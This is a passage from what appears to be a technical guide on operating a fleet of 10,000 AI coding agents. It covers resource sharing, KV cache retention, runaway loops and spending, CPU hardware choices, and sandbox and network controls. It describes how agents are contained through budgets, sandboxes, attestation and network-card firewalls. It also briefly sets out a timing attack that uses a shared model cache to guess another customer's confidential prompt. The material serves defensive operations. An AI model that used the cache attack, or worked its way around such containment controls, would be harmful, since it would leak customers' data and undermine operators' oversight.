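| Submit the proposal | The agent can withdraw it, but colleagues may have read it and automated checks may have run it | Before submission, if outsiders can read it |
| Merge and release the change | A second change can restore the old code, but not recall invoices sent meanwhile | Every time |
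| Delete remote data or publish a package | This depends on the service | Every time, and the repair's tokens should allow neither |

Most of the repair can therefore run without interruption. The proposal is already a staged change, because the invoicing program stays the same until a colleague accepts the proposal. The tests should use a fake database and mail server, since emails sent to real customers can't be undone.

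With 10,000 repairs, the company also has to find the changes it wants to reverse. If a package turns out to be malicious, the records should show every repair that installed it and every proposal that followed. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that the company could search for these changes instead of tracing them by hand.

Reversing one agent's work can also damage another's. If a later repair uses the corrected date function, removing the correction would break that repair. The company should merge the changes in small batches and test each reversal before applying it, because later changes may depend on earlier ones.

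## Sharing machines among many agents

The company with 10,000 repairs will run many of them on each machine, where they compete for memory, processor time and access to the model. Operators have long shared machines among web services, but an agent uses a machine differently.

A web service answers many short requests. Its memory use is fairly steady, and its load follows the time of day. It usually keeps lasting data in a separate database, so the operator can restart a copy with little disruption. A coding agent fixing a bug keeps the same sandbox until it finishes. The sandbox is nearly idle while the agent waits for the model, then may need several processor cores and a gigabyte of memory for a few seconds to run a test.

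The idle time makes it attractive to pack many sandboxes onto each machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One installation of nearly 160 machines, with about 30,000 cores, has run around 380,000 sandboxes at once, or more than twelve per core. This requires overcommitment, which means promising the sandboxes more resources in total than the machine has, on the assumption that they won't all need them at the same moment.

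### What AgentCgroup measured

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a machine's resources agents use. They had Claude Code work on 111 repository faults from the SWE-rebench benchmark with GLM-4.7-Flash running on a local graphics processor, and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the cloud, for a total of 144 runs. Each ran in a container without resource limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory.

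| Activity | Share of the time from start to finish |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 40–45% |
| Starting the container and the harness | 31–48% |
| Running tools | 13–24% |

According to the paper, 55 to 60% of the time passes outside the model. Most of that time is spent on start-up, mainly because the container software had to adjust file ownership in images of up to 17.3 GB. The figure therefore doesn't mean that agents spend longer on tools than on the model. A pool of ready sandboxes would avoid much of the start-up delay.

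Memory ran short before processor time, and average processor use was below 14% of one core. The harness needed about 185 MB throughout, and tests or package installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB against an average of 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. The paper's summary could be read as giving this ratio for agents in general.

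Demand depended more on the command than on the tool. Shell commands that ran tests caused memory spikes of 518 MB at the 95th percentile with Haiku, while Git commands averaged 13.5 MB. Past runs predicted later ones poorly, since three attempts at the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. The study covers only one harness and one benchmark, but the pattern of long quiet periods and short bursts should be common to most coding agents.

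### Why a single cap fails

Linux can apply two kinds of memory limit to a container. At a hard limit, the kernel kills a process if it cannot free enough memory. At a soft limit, it slows the container's processes and tries to reclaim memory from them.

Suppose a repair lasts ten minutes and uses 200 MB, except for ten seconds when the tests need 2,000 MB. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the measurements. The average is

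$$\frac{590 \times 200 + 10 \times 2{,}000}{600} = 230 \text{ MB}.$$

For ten such repairs on one machine, the operator has roughly these choices:

| Arrangement | Memory set aside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hard cap of 230 MB each | 2.3 GB | The kernel kills every test |
| A reservation of 2,000 MB each | 20 GB | Every repair finishes, but almost nine-tenths of the memory is idle on average |
| A cap of 2,000 MB each within a shared 8 GB | 8 GB | Every repair finishes unless four tests coincide |

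The shared arrangement is the best value. If the tests start at unrelated times, four or more will run at once on a given machine only about 1/67,000 of the time, but there would probably still be a few such collisions across the 1,000 machines needed for 10,000 repairs. If the company starts all the repairs together from one template, the tests will tend to coincide, and collisions will be far more common than this estimate.

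A soft limit on the whole container also slows the harness if the harness runs inside it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues add that killing a container can destroy the agent's conversation. Both objections are weaker for the date repair because its harness runs outside the sandbox, so a kill would end the test but leave the conversation intact.

### Limits for each command

AgentCgroup puts every shell command in its own control group, inside a larger group for the whole task, so a test can have a higher limit than a Git command. When high-priority work runs short of memory, small eBPF programs in the kernel delay memory requests from low-priority work. They can also freeze a command instead of killing it. These programs run in the kernel because programs outside it often react too slowly to short bursts of memory use.

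The agent can also declare that its next command will need a lot of memory. If the kernel kills the command anyway, AgentCgroup adds an explanation to the error output so the model can try something smaller, such as running one test instead of the full set. The operator's limit on the whole task should override these declarations, since a misled agent could ask for the maximum every time.

The researchers tested the kernel controls by replaying recorded memory use at 50 times the original speed. Three tasks needed about 1,233 MB together but had only 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one of them without AgentCgroup, but all three finished with it, and the high-priority task took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority task's memory requests fell by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

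These results are preliminary. The prototype needed kernel patches that were still under review, and a replay has no model to respond to explanations, so it can't show whether agents would adapt as intended.

### Making a command wait for room

Slowing a command can also mislead the agent. If the date test has a 30-second time limit and fails because the machine is busy, the model may start changing code that was already correct. Agents that tune software for speed are even more easily misled, because they choose their next change based on measured running times.

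*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises AgentCgroup for slowing commands for too long, and instead delays the start of a command. A proxy between the harness and the model holds back any reply that contains a demanding tool call until the machine has room. The delay looks like a slow model to the harness. TideSand predicts each call's processor use from the largest peak in the sandbox's last three calls. It can also move an idle sandbox's memory to disk and restore it just before the next command.

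On three benchmarks, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as a system that reserved fixed resources for every agent. On AlgoTune, where agents try to make programs faster, it reduced the error in the final scores by a factor of 19, measured against the scores from runs with reserved resources.

If the machine becomes overloaded despite these precautions, TideSand can shut down a sandbox, restore a checkpoint and run the command again later. Rerunning the command is fine for the date test, but it could repeat any action the command had already taken outside the sandbox.

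*TenonAgent* (2026) gives further evidence that memory growth needs active control. With 8 GB to share, its agents had no out-of-memory failures. When the developers removed the control on memory growth, the agents had three failures and the whole workload took 44% longer.

### Whether to keep the model's cache during a tool call

Idle agents also occupy memory on the graphics processors that run the model. As a model reads text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it can continue without reprocessing earlier text. The cache is particularly useful for agents because each turn adds a little new text to a long conversation.

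*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests from a production agent platform. The median request contained about 70,000 input tokens and produced 188 output tokens. (Tokens here are short pieces of text, not login tokens.) In the median request, 98.1% of the input came from the cache.

When the model asks to run the date test, the server can keep the repair's cache in the graphics processor's memory, where it takes space from other requests. It can also discard the cache and recompute it when the test result arrives. *TokenCake* (2025) instead moves the cache to the machine's ordinary memory and brings it back before the agent resumes.

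When other requests are waiting, many servers discard a cache once the model finishes replying. This works reasonably well when a person takes a minute to type, but it is wasteful when an agent runs a test that takes a second. Keeping every cache is not a solution either. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) found that caching the reusable text in the agent workloads it studied would take 3 to 134 GB with GLM-4.7, and that waiting times varied widely.

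Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuum*, set a time limit for each cache. If the tool finishes in time, the agent resumes at once. Otherwise, the server frees the memory. Continuum chooses the limit $\tau$ that maximises

$$P(\tau)\,(Q\eta + R) - \tau.$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the share of past calls to the same tool that finished within $\tau$ seconds. $R$ is the time needed to recompute or reload the cache, and $Q$ is the average time a returning request waits in the queue after losing its cache. $\eta$ measures how reliably an agent's past progress indicates that it is close to finishing. The cache's size cancels out because a larger cache takes more memory to keep but also saves more.

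Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping the cache would save six seconds. Of ten earlier test runs, seven finished within one second, two more finished within four seconds, and one took a minute.

| Time limit | Expected saving minus cost |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 |
| 1 second | 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2 |
| 4 seconds | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 |
| 60 seconds | 1.0 × 6 − 60 = −54 |

Continuum would keep the cache for one second, even though it would then lose the cache three times in ten. *SAGA* (2026) uses a simpler rule. By default, it keeps the cache long enough to cover 95% of expected calls, but it shortens that time when the graphics processor's memory is more than 70% full.

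In the main tests, Continuum reduced delay by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.10 to 3.22. The improvement of "over 8x" in the paper's summary comes from one unnamed company's test system. Tool time in the coding workload averaged under a second, which favours keeping the cache, but shell commands averaged four to six seconds in AgentCgroup's measurements.

In the production data, setting a separate time limit for each type of tool seems to help fairly little. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues modelled separate limits and found that they reduced recomputation by 6.4%, 1.0% and 13.9% at three memory budgets, compared with the best single limit using the same amount of memory. Their model used limits of several minutes and ignored queueing, so it doesn't contradict Continuum's results. Still, an operator could reasonably begin with one limit for all tools and add separate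 limits only if measurements justify them.

openEuler spreads the cache over several tiers of memory and storage. A global index records where each piece is, so that another machine can reuse it, and the scheduler tries to predict which pieces an agent will need next. According to It's FOSS (2026), throughput rises by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and the wait for the first piece of output falls by 30 to 70% "in targeted scenarios". The article gives no test conditions. It also repeats the same two ranges for a different openEuler feature and different measures, so they are weak evidence.

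A comparable project combines the model server vLLM with Mooncake, a store that shares the cache among machines. *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake*, by Qiao, Le and colleagues, reports 3.8 times the throughput on realistic agent workloads. This figure also comes from the developers, but they at least name the workload type and the hardware, which included up to 60 of Nvidia's GB200 processors.

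### Letting agents tune the operating system

Agents can also adjust the system that runs them. The Linux scheduler decides which process gets a processor core next, and its default rules have to suit every kind of work. Since Linux 6.12, a feature called sched_ext has let administrators replace these rules with an eBPF program.

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked Claude Code to write a simple scheduler without special support. Only one of three attempts succeeded, and it took 33 minutes and cost $6. The agent needed administrator rights and could have crashed the machine. Its scheduler was slower than the default for some workloads.

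Their framework, SchedCP, gives an agent a narrower set of tools through MCP. The agent can examine the workload, then configure an existing scheduler, modify one or write a new one. It cannot install the result directly. SchedCP applies these checks:

1. The kernel's eBPF verifier checks that the program uses memory safely and always terminates.
2. A separate analysis looks for scheduling faults, such as a process that never gets a turn.
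3. SchedCP tests the scheduler's correctness and speed in a micro-VM.
4. If it passes, SchedCP issues a signed permission for a monitored trial, and restores the old scheduler if performance falls.

| Work | What the agent chose | Gain over the Linux default |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | An existing scheduler, improved on a second attempt | 1.79 times as fast |
| A benchmark of scheduling delays | An existing scheduler, after three revisions | 99th-percentile delay better by a factor of 2.11, and 1.60 times the throughput |
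| Batches with 39 short jobs and one long one | A new scheduler that starts the longest job first | 20% lower average delay |

SchedCP also reduced the cost of producing a scheduler to $0.45 and the time to two and a half minutes. The results are averages of three runs with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. The two largest gains came from choosing an existing scheduler, and an experienced administrator might have made the same choices.

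The evaluation measured speed but did not test whether the checks would stop a harmful scheduler. A scheduler also affects every process on the machine, so one that speeds up a long job may delay another customer's short tests. The company should try this only on machines that do one kind of work, and its rule for restoring the old scheduler should cover the slowest repairs as well as the average.

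### Starvation, runaway spending and leaks

Agents that share machines can harm one another without any attacker being involved. Each kind of trouble needs its own limit.

| Trouble | Limits that address it | How it first shows |
|---|---|---|
| One agent starves the others | Caps on each repair's memory, processor time, processes and disk use, and a fair share of the model's queue | Unrelated repairs slow down or fail at the same time |
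| An agent repeats itself | Maximum turns and elapsed time, with an early stop if nothing changes | The same command returns the same output and no file changes |
| Spending runs away | A budget enforced outside the agent, and a time limit on idle sandboxes | Cost per finished repair rises |
| A shared model cache reveals another customer's text | A separate cache for each customer | A customer's first request is unexpectedly fast, or one account sends many slight variations of a prompt |
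| A shared memory store reveals private data | A separate store for each customer or repository | One repair retrieves text from another's repository |

Requests can starve in the model's queue even if every sandbox stays within its limits. According to slides presented to the IETF, the internet standards body, a gateway may put interactive and background agents in the same queue with the same priority. A developer at a laptop could then wait behind 10,000 repairs that nobody needs until morning. The company should reserve some model capacity for interactive work.

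Limits on individual agents are also easy to evade if an agent can start more agents. DSec's quotas are a good model. An authorised agent can create a subproject and pass on part of its quota, but the subproject can never exceed its parent's limits. If a repair starts ten search agents, all ten should draw on the repair's original budget.

Loops are harder to detect, because repetition is often legitimate. In AgentCgroup's measurements, 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs had at least three consecutive shell calls with the same test command, and one agent made 56 in a row. Some of these agents were probably editing code between tests. A rule that stops an agent after three identical commands would end many good repairs. It is better to count repeats only when both the output and the files stay the same. Repeated runs can also leave up to 502 MB of memory occupied, so a slow rise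 in memory use is another useful sign of a loop.

An agent stuck in a loop can be expensive if nobody notices. On the production platform, the median time between the starts of successive automatic requests was 8.29 seconds. At that rate, a stuck agent would make about 3,500 requests in eight hours. With 70,000 input tokens per request, it would process about 243 million tokens, which would cost about $120 at a hypothetical price of $0.50 per million. If one repair in a hundred got stuck, the company would lose roughly $12,000 overnight.

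Provider invoices and daily spending reports arrive too late to prevent this. The gateway to the model should deduct the maximum possible cost of each request from the repair's budget before sending it, then return the unused amount. A limit on turns has the same problem as a memory cap, because legitimate use varies widely. On the production platform, the median session had two requests, but one in a hundred had at least 250. The company should base its limit on completed repairs of the same kind and add some margin.

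Sandboxes can cost more than the model. When Li, Li and colleagues ran agents on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, sandboxes accounted for 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. A token budget alone would not limit spending on an idle agent that holds a large sandbox. DSec lets users set an idle timeout for this, which is 300 seconds in its example.

A shared model cache can leak information even if nobody reads the cache directly. If two customers send requests that begin with the same text, the server may reuse one customer's cached results to reply faster to the other. An attacker could submit guesses about how a confidential prompt begins and measure which ones return quickly. TokenCake limits reuse to a single agent except for shared opening text, but that exception is enough for this attack if different customers share the cache. Sharing the cache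 among the company's own 10,000 repairs is much safer, as long as all of them are allowed to read the same code.

A shared memory store, where agents save notes for later tasks, can disclose text directly. The company should keep a separate store for each repository and keep login credentials out of all of them. To test the separation, an operator can put a unique, harmless phrase in one repository, run a repair there, and then ask agents working on other repositories to retrieve the phrase.

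## Choosing processors, memory and racks for agents

The company has to rent or buy the machines that its 10,000 repairs will share. Each repair uses two kinds of processor in turn. Accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), run the model, because they can do thousands of similar calculations at once. General-purpose processors (CPUs) run nearly everything else, including the harness, the sandboxes, the package installers, the tests and the software that schedules them.

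In the date repair, an accelerator produces the request to run the test, a CPU runs it, and an accelerator then processes the error message. A single agent rarely needs both at once, but a fleet needs both all the time because some of its agents are waiting for the model while others are running commands. The buyer has to decide how many CPUs to provide for each accelerator, how much memory they need, and whether to pay for CPUs designed for agents.

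### How much of the work falls on the CPU

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) measured the CPU's role in five kinds of agent. They used two machines with fast CPUs, one with a workstation accelerator and the other with Nvidia's faster H200.

| Agent's task | Activity measured | Share of total time, slower accelerator | Share of total time, faster accelerator |
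|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from a 115 GB document collection | Searching the collection | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry with large molecules | Calculating molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answer questions from web pages | Summarising the pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Write code | Running shell commands and Python | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Solve arithmetic problems | Everything except the model, mainly an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

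The coding result is the most useful for the date repair. A faster accelerator reduces the time the model takes, so running the commands takes a larger share of the total time.

Raj and colleagues also measured dynamic energy, the energy a processor uses beyond what it draws when idle. The CPU used 61% of this energy in the document search. In the coding task, its share was 10 to 16% when up to eight tasks ran together and 33% when 128 did.

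The study's design raises the CPU's share. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models, so they probably replied faster. The document search compared each question with the whole collection instead of using a quicker approximate index. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

Later work with larger models supports a weaker version of the finding. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications, most of which used recent models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In five of them, work outside the model took about as long as the model did, or longer. The desktop took over 70% of a desktop-operating agent's time, and experiments took 90% of a machine-learning research agent's time. But in the AgentCgroup measurements, commands took much less time than the model did.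 CPUs are the main bottleneck for some agents, but probably not for an ordinary coding agent.

### Nvidia's Vera and the argument for fast cores

Nvidia's Vera is the most prominent CPU marketed for agents. Nvidia's preliminary specifications give it 88 cores, up to 1.5 TB of memory, and up to 1.2 TB per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which the cores can read and write memory. With every core busy, each gets about 14 GB per second. Nvidia says in a technical post that this is roughly three times the rate per core in conventional data-centre CPUs.

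Vera can also connect directly to Nvidia's accelerators through the NVLink-C2C link, at up to 1.8 TB per second. This speed makes little difference to the date repair, since a test result is usually a few kilobytes of text. The link is more useful for moving KV caches out of the accelerators' memory. Chang and colleagues found that one Claude Code session with a DeepSeek V4 model could need 11 GB of cache, which the link could in principle move in about a hundredth of a second. Only machines that contain both CPUs and accelerators have this link, so Nvidia's CPU-only rack communicates with accelerators over a network.

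Nvidia's main argument is that agents need fast cores, because an agent can't choose its next step until the current command has finished. A server with twice as many cores can run twice as many repairs at once, but it won't finish any one of them sooner. Nvidia also argues that cloud computing led CPU makers to design chips that suit agents poorly. Cloud providers rent out machines by the core, so they wanted many cheap cores on each chip.

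The argument is strongest for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by attempting tasks and software scores the results. If a test finishes after the next training round has begun, its score may arrive too late to use, wasting the accelerator time spent on that attempt.

Nvidia also claims that slow CPUs leave expensive accelerators idle, but this is less convincing for the company's fleet, where the accelerators can work on thousands of other repairs while one runs its test. A slow test delays its own repair without necessarily leaving an accelerator idle, though it ties up accelerator memory for longer if the server keeps that repair's cache.

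### What "more than 22,500 environments" means

Nvidia sells a rack with 256 Vera processors and says that it supports more than 22,500 concurrent CPU environments. The figure seems to be a count of cores:

$$256 \times 88 = 22{,}528.$$

It therefore assumes one core for each environment. Nvidia's technical post describes the same arrangement for training, where a single core often runs one test environment from start to finish. The figure is a planning assumption about capacity, not a measurement of 22,500 running agents.

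One core is a reasonable allowance for a coding agent. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's actions on 39 command-line tasks and replayed them on an Intel desktop processor under different settings. Giving one agent four cores instead of one made the typical task at most 5% faster. Tasks that compile large programs can use many more cores, so a rack running only such tasks would support fewer environments.

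For agents that spend much of their time waiting, the figure may be too low. DeepSeek's platform has run more than twelve sandboxes per core. At that density the rack's cores could serve over 270,000 sandboxes, but the 200 TB of memory in the recommended configuration is only enough for 100,000 at 2 GB each.

The rack also needs a building that can supply enough power and support liquid cooling for the whole rack. Each of the 256 processors can draw 250 to 450 watts, so together they could need up to 115 kilowatts. A company without such a building would have to rent capacity or buy individual Vera servers, some of which are air-cooled.

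### Vendor figures and outside tests

Nvidia gives different figures for Vera's speed advantage over x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. It claims up to 1.5 times their speed on sandbox work in the technical post, but 1.8 times on the rack's product page and in a later post. Nvidia also reports a test by the AI search company Perplexity, in which Vera copied a repository and ran its tests about 1.5 times as fast as an x86 processor. That task is similar to the date repair, but the only available account of the test is Nvidia's summary.

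Phoronix, a website that tests hardware under Linux, published the first outside benchmarks of Nvidia's Vera CPU. According to HotHardware, Vera was on average about 11% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P. Nvidia selected the tests and hosted them at its headquarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike* also reports that Nvidia dictated which kinds of work Phoronix could assess. Nvidia wrote that the tests centred on the work Vera was designed for. The selection favoured Vera, though the measurements may well be accurate.

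The results also don't clearly support the claim about individual cores. Vera delivered 11% more work than the 64-core AMD chip with 37.5% more cores, which would be roughly a fifth less work per core if every test had used all the cores. By the same calculation, Vera would be more than twice as fast per core as the 128-core Intel chip. These figures are rough because some of the tests surely didn't use every core, but they suggest that Nvidia's advantage depends heavily on which x86 processor a buyer would otherwise choose.

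AMD has since released a newer generation. PCQuest's *As AI agents multiply, AMD's Zen 6 EPYC processors* reports AMD's claim that systems with its EPYC 9996 deliver up to 3.7 times the performance of Vera systems and 2.2 times that of systems with the Xeon 6980P. If both figures come from the same kind of test, they imply that the Intel system is about 1.7 times as fast as Vera, whereas Phoronix found Vera 1.55 times as fast as the same Intel chip. The tests may differ in workload and in the number of processors per system, and AMD estimated Vera's performance internally instead of measuring it.

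A buyer can avoid much of this by renting one machine of each type and running a few hundred real repairs on it. The machines should be as busy as in normal use, since a core that is fast on an idle machine may slow down when the cores around it are busy. The buyer can then compare the cost per finished repair, including package installation.

### Rival processors

AMD's new range includes high-frequency processors, which reach 5.3 GHz and are meant to serve accelerators, and high-density processors for running many agents. AMD says some of its racks can run 73,728 threads, compared with 45,056 in Nvidia's. A thread is a sequence of instructions. A core in either company's chips can usually run two threads at once, but they share its circuits, so the thread count overstates how many tests can run at full speed. AMD also estimates that its high-density chips support about 3.3 times as many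 agents per watt as Nvidia's Vera.

Intel's position in 2026 depends more on how many conventional server processors it can make than on any processor designed specially for agents. Its Xeons run the software most companies already have.

Arm's influence comes largely through other companies' chips. It licenses processor designs and an instruction set, the basic commands a processor can run. Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt all use Arm's core designs. Microsoft announced the 132-core Cobalt 200 in November 2025. Cloud companies design these chips for their own data centres, so customers can rent them but can't put them in their own racks. The provider's price for a finished job therefore matters more to customers than the chip's benchmarks.

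Vera also uses the Arm instruction set, although Nvidia designed its cores. For the date repair, compatibility may matter more than speed. If the invoicing program normally runs on x86 servers, some of its packages may lack an Arm version, and a test that passes on Arm could still fail in production. The company should run at least the final test on the type of processor its customers use.

### Sizing the fleet of 10,000 agents

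Equipment makers often discuss this problem as a ratio of CPUs to accelerators. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, reported that the ratio had become more important than ever to the largest cloud companies. But the ratios in use vary widely. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 accelerators and 36 Vera processors, or 44 cores per accelerator. Adiletta and colleagues mention an agent-scheduling system, SwarmX, whose developers tested it on nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 accelerators, or roughly 1,000 cores per accelerator. The company's own workload will give a better estimate of the ratio it needs than these examples.

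Suppose each step of a repair takes 12 seconds of model time and 8 seconds of tool time. These figures are invented. If the agents are at unrelated points in their work, the number of commands running at any moment is about

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{8}{12 + 8} = 4{,}000.$$

Of the company's 10,000 agents, 4,000 are running commands and the other 6,000 are waiting for the model. With one core per running command, the company needs 4,000 cores, or 46 Vera processors, which is less than a fifth of the number in Nvidia's rack.

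The estimate is probably high. In the AgentCgroup measurements, commands took roughly 22 to 38% of the time, excluding start-up, so 10,000 agents would have 2,200 to 3,800 commands running at once. Many commands also leave their core partly idle. Agents used less than 14% of a core each on average, so 10,000 of them would keep fewer than 1,400 cores busy. Some spare capacity is still necessary for times when many tests run at once.

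The steps may also be shorter than 20 seconds. Most were that short in the production data that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues analysed, though one in ten took more than 51 seconds. If model time and tool time shrink in the same proportion, the number of running commands doesn't change.

Memory needs depend on the total number of sandboxes, not just the number running, because a sandbox can keep its memory while the agent waits for the model. At 2 GB each, 10,000 sandboxes need 20 TB. Fourteen Vera processors with the maximum memory installed could hold that much. The 46 processors in the first estimate would need about 435 GB each.

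Chang and colleagues found that the median sandbox's memory use peaked at about 0.8 GB, while the largest reached 28 GB during compilation and tests. An allowance of 2 GB per sandbox is therefore more than enough for most repairs but far too little for a few. A shared memory reserve can cover the brief peaks that exceed it.

The model's caches could take even more memory. If every repair needed the 11 GB that Chang and colleagues measured in their largest case, the fleet's caches would total 110 TB. A company that rents access to a model doesn't buy this memory, but the provider's prices have to cover its cost.

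The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | Agents | Commands running | Waiting for the model | Sandbox memory | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 20 TB | 500 |
| Model three times as fast, same number of agents | 10,000 | 6,667 | 3,333 | 20 TB | 833 |
| Model three times as fast, same amount of work per second | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 12 TB | 500 |
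| Half the agents paused for a person's approval | 5,000 active, 5,000 paused | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10 TB, plus 10 TB on disk | 250 |

Faster models increase the demand for CPUs if the company keeps 10,000 agents running, because the agents finish more steps per second and each step includes a command. If the company instead has a fixed number of repairs to do each hour, it needs the same number of cores as before and less memory, since each repair occupies its sandbox for less time.

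Pausing sandboxes saves memory, but the length of the pause matters. If the company moved all 2 GB to disk whenever an agent waited for the model, it would have to write 1 TB and read 1 TB every second:

$$500 \text{ steps per second} \times 2 \text{ GB} = 1{,}000 \text{ GB per second}.$$

Few storage systems could do this at a sensible price. Moving only the memory that a waiting sandbox uses would greatly reduce the traffic. Pausing works better during long waits, and Chang and colleagues found that agents in production often sit idle for minutes or hours between steps. In their experiment, moving idle agents' state out of memory reduced memory use by a factor of 4.6.

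### Whether agents need new hardware or more of the existing kind

The case for special processors depends on how much a faster core shortens a repair. When Adiletta and colleagues raised the processor's clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz, the CPU's part of a typical task ran only about 1.15 times as fast. Doubling memory speed changed the result by about 1%. A command may spend much of its time waiting for files, the network or other programs, and a faster clock does little to shorten those waits.

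In the fleet example, a 1.15-times speed-up would cut the 8 seconds of tool time to about 7, and the whole step from 20 seconds to 19. With the 1.5-times speed-up that Nvidia claims for Vera, the step would take 17.3 seconds, or 13% less. Fast cores become more valuable as models get faster. With a model three times as fast, the same 1.5-times speed-up would shorten the step from 12 seconds to 9.3, or by 22%.

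The same experiments lend some support to Nvidia's design when the processor is busy. With eight agents running at once, each on its own core, the typical task took about 20% longer than with one agent, because the agents competed for parts of the chip that cores share, such as the largest cache and the path to memory. Raising the clock speed under this load made tasks 1.34 times as fast, and speeding up the shared parts also helped. Vera's high bandwidth per core addresses this competition. But the experiments replayed a small workload on a desktop chip with eight fast cores, so they can't show how an 88-core server processor will behave. A core's speed also depends on its design, not just its clock speed.

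Better scheduling can achieve as much as new processors in some cases. Raj and colleagues found that going from 64 to 128 simultaneous coding tasks made the average shell command take 1.5 to 1.9 times as long, because there were more commands than cores, while the model's replies slowed by only 6 to 18%. An operator can limit how many requests are in progress at once, a change that takes an afternoon on existing machines. In a test with the web agent, a limit of 64 instead of 256 raised throughput by a factor of 1.7 and cut the 90th-percentile processing time by a factor of 3.9.

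Existing machines may also have spare capacity at night. On the platform that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but the accelerators still drew 80% as much power. Repairs that nobody needs until morning could use some of that capacity.

Buyers seem to want large numbers of conventional CPUs as well as new designs. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the shortage of AI hardware had spread to server processors and that suppliers were pushing Chinese cloud companies into long-term commitments. *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (James, 2026) cited a report that prices had risen by more than 40%. The agreements reportedly guaranteed volumes for about a year without fixing the price, and some lasted two years or longer.

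Server processors were still in short supply in November. According to Business Today's *Intel is diverting chip making capacity to meet AI demand*, Intel was converting part of an Oregon factory from laptop processors to server processors. Its chief financial officer said shortages of silicon wafers and substrates, the bases on which chips are mounted, were limiting its supply of server processors. The market researcher Counterpoint expected data-centre CPU sales to grow about sevenfold between 2025 and 2031, to roughly $235 billion.

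Shortages of wafers and substrates would also raise prices, so high prices don't prove that agents are the main cause. The companies and analysts who credit agents with the growth often stand to gain from that explanation. Still, Intel is making room for more of its ordinary server chips, and customers are committing to buy them a year ahead. This fits the view that agents mostly need more of the existing kind of chip.

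Existing CPUs are enough for the 10,000 repairs. The company should first limit how many commands run at once and pause sandboxes during long waits, then compare prices for the capacity it still needs. Special processors make more sense for an AI laboratory that trains models on millions of test runs, or for a service whose users pay for quick answers. Measuring its own workload can also help a company avoid buying thousands of unnecessary cores at 2026 prices.

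### What hardware can add to safety

Some processors can protect a repair's data from the host machine that runs it. Normally, an administrator who controls the host, or an attacker who has taken it over, can read the memory of every virtual machine on it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain. AMD and Intel have sold server processors with this feature for several years, and Nvidia lists it for Vera. Microsoft says Cobalt 200 encrypts memory by default. That protects against someone who removes or taps the memory chips, but it doesn't by itself stop the host's software from reading a virtual machine's memory.

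Encryption is more useful with attestation, a way for a machine to prove what software it started with. For the date repair, it could work like this:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial software and settings.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer's certificates vouch for.
3. The company's token service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved one.
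4. If they match, the service sends the repository token in a form that only this virtual machine can decrypt.

A dishonest employee of the cloud provider then couldn't read the token from memory or get it by starting an altered copy of the machine. The company still has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and someone with physical access to the server can also defeat the protection. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD servers using a cheap device attached to the memory.

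Confidential computing protects the virtual machine from the host. An operator who runs agents needs a sandbox at least as much, to protect the host from the code inside it. Encryption also hides even more from the host's monitoring tools than a micro-VM does. The accelerator that runs the model needs equivalent protection, or the source code will be readable there.

Attestation can prove that the approved harness started, but not which instructions the model later read.

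A firewall in the host's kernel stops working if malicious code takes over that kernel. A network processor can still apply rules to every connection that leaves the server, because it is a separate small computer on the server's network card, with its own cores and software. Amazon has used similar cards in its cloud for years. Nvidia attaches a BlueField-4 card to each processor in the Vera rack, partly so that networking and security tasks don't take capacity from the agents.

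For the date repair, the card could allow connections to the package registry and the model gateway and block the rest of the company's network. The rule would hold even if a malicious package escaped its sandbox and took full control of the server, as long as the server could not change the card's settings. Two sandboxes on the same server might still reach each other, because traffic between them may never pass through the card. An operator can check the setup by removing the host's own firewall rules on a test machine and trying to reach a blocked address.

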